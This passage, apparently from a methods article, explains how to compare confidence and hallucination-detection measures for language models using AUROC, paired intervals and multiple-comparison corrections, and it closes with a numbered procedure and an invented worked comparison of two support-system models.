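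Jiang and colleagues' significance tests have a separate problem. On questions about fables, TRACED had an AUROC of 0.7191 and a simple classifier had 0.7177, with intervals of ±0.018 and ±0.021. They report a p-value of 0.034 for this difference of 0.0014. But the standard error of a difference cannot be smaller than the gap between the two standard errors, which is at least 0.001 here even after allowing for rounding. The difference is therefore at most 1.4 standard errors, so the two-sided p-value should be at least 0.17.

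What to resample depends on whether the result should apply to new questions or new models. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, tested whether a model's direct answer agrees with the one it reaches by answering simpler sub-questions in turn. Their 24,624 model-question pairs came from 12 models that answered the same questions, so they grouped the pairs by question when calculating standard errors for a regression. This measures uncertainty about new questions. To estimate how much their score improved AUROC, they resampled the 12 paired differences, one per model. This measures uncertainty about new models, for which the sample is small even though there are thousands of questions.

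### Many comparisons

An analyst who makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good measures has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides this level by the number of comparisons. Servajean and Servajean used it for nine comparisons of AUROC, which raised the required z-score from 1.96 to 2.77.

Holm's method, which Pollet and McDermott used, offers the same protection as Bonferroni's but can detect more differences. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, where k is the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. For p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.016, 0.03 and 0.2, only the first is significant under Bonferroni's limit of 0.01. Holm's first four limits are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167 and 0.025, so the first three are significant.

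These corrections do not help if the analyst tries many options and reports only the best. Cherif highlights an AUROC of 0.915 as the highest among 54 combinations of detector, model and subject area. That combination had 50 answers, and 93% of all answers in its subject area were hallucinations. If this model was typical, it got only three or four of the 50 right. The highest of so many imprecise estimates will usually be too high.

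Cherif also reversed three detectors' scores after finding that they ranked answers the wrong way on the test data. One of them had a pooled AUROC of 0.454 after the reversal and would have had 0.546 without it. Analysts should choose the direction of a score, the prompt and the model layer on data separate from the test set, then test the chosen version once.

### Statistical and practical differences

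With enough data, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Because their samples were so large, Servajean and Servajean also treated AUROC differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as too small to matter. They called a difference practically significant if its 95% interval was entirely outside this range, negligible if it was entirely inside, and inconclusive otherwise. Some differences between models were statistically significant but negligible.

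The limit should depend on the use, and the analyst should set it before seeing the results. The formula for AUGRC gives one way to choose it. For a fixed set of answers, raising AUROC by 0.05 lowers AUGRC by 0.05 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Averaged over all levels of coverage, this prevents 0.6 wrong answers per 100 questions at 87% accuracy and 1.25 at 50% accuracy.

A large Cohen's d does not establish a practical difference either, especially since researchers use the name for more than one quantity. Cherif calculates it from the differences in AUROC between two detectors across nine combinations of model and subject area. The printed intervals imply that this d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences:

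| Comparison | Average AUROC difference | Cohen's d across combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples, compared with an entailment classifier | 0.203 | 1.21 |
| Self-evaluation, compared with a language-model judge | 0.129 | 1.48 |

The second comparison has the smaller difference but the larger d, because the difference varied less across the nine combinations. A detector that beat another by about 0.010 every time, with a standard deviation of 0.002, would have a d of 5 even though the gain was negligible.

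This d measures how consistent one detector's advantage is, not how well either detector separates correct answers from wrong ones. Self-evaluation had a pooled AUROC of 0.688. If its scores were normally distributed, that would correspond to a d of about 0.7 between correct and wrong answers, less than half the 1.48 in the table.

### A procedure

1. **Fix the use.** Decide whether the scores will be used to withhold answers, choose among several answers to one question, or find answers for a person to check. Set the smallest difference that would matter.
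2. **Fix the answers and labels.** Apply every confidence measure to the same answers from a model, with the same correctness labels. If a measure requires a prompt that changes the answers, treat it as a different system.
3. **Check a sample of labels by hand.** Sample answers marked right and answers marked wrong separately. Jiang and colleagues checked 100 labels from their language-model judge and found over 95% agreement, but a random 100 labels for a model with 96% accuracy would include only about four marked wrong.
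4. **Plot both distributions and count the distinct scores.** After the later version of the training in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, 992 of 1,000 answers had a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, tested two systems that look up information before answering. In 42% of one system's errors and 59% of the other's, all five samples agreed, so agreement could not rank those errors.
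5. **Choose a rank measure and an operating point.** AUROC is a reasonable default for the first. The second could be the error rate at the coverage the system will use.
6. **Report accuracy and the number of errors.** Readers need both to judge the precision of an AUROC and the quality of the system.
7. **Calculate results for each dataset before averaging.** This prevents differences in difficulty between datasets from inflating or hiding separation.
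8. **Give paired intervals.** Report an interval for each difference, resample whole questions, and correct for the number of comparisons.

### An invented comparison

A company wants a support system that passes the 20% of questions it answers least confidently to staff. It is considering two models, X and Y, and two confidence measures: the confidence percentage the model writes and the mean log-probability of its tokens. Using log-probabilities would require extra engineering, so the team decides in advance to use them only if they raise AUROC by at least 0.03.

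The team collects 1,000 billing questions and 1,000 technical ones, with one answer per question from each model. For each model, two people check 50 answers marked right and 50 marked wrong. They find that the grader rejects correct dates written in an unexpected format, so they fix the rule and relabel all the answers. The plots show that the stated percentages take only 14 distinct values, so the team breaks ties at the 20% cut-off at random.

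| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Errors | AUROC, stated percentage | AUROC, log-probability | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, billing | 90% | 100 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) |
| X, technical | 80% | 200 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.10) |
| Y, billing | 96% | 40 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |
| Y, technical | 90% | 100 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |

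For model X, the average gain from log-probabilities is 0.065, with an interval of 0.038 to 0.092. The whole interval lies above 0.03, so the gain is large enough to matter, and it remains significant after Holm's correction for two comparisons. For model Y, the average gain is 0.025, with an interval of −0.014 to 0.064. This result is inconclusive and does not show that the measures are equally good. Y made fewer than half as many errors as X, so the same 2,000 questions give a less precise comparison for Y. Narrowing Y's interval to ±0.02 would take nearly four times as many questions.

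The team then counts the wrong answers that customers would receive when the system withholds 20% of answers in each dataset:

| System | Wrong answers among the 1,600 given | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| X, stated percentage | 174 | 10.9% |
| X, log-probability | 148 | 9.3% |
| Y, stated percentage | 67 | 4.2% |
| Y, log-probability | 61 | 3.8% |

With log-probabilities, the two models have almost the same average AUROC, 0.785 for X and 0.79 for Y, but X gives more than twice as many wrong answers. The difference in error rate is 5.4 percentage points, with a paired interval of 3.9 to 7.0. The team should choose Y. It can start with Y's stated percentages, since Y makes fewer errors with them than X does with either measure. It can then collect more of Y's errors before deciding whether log-probabilities are worth the extra work.
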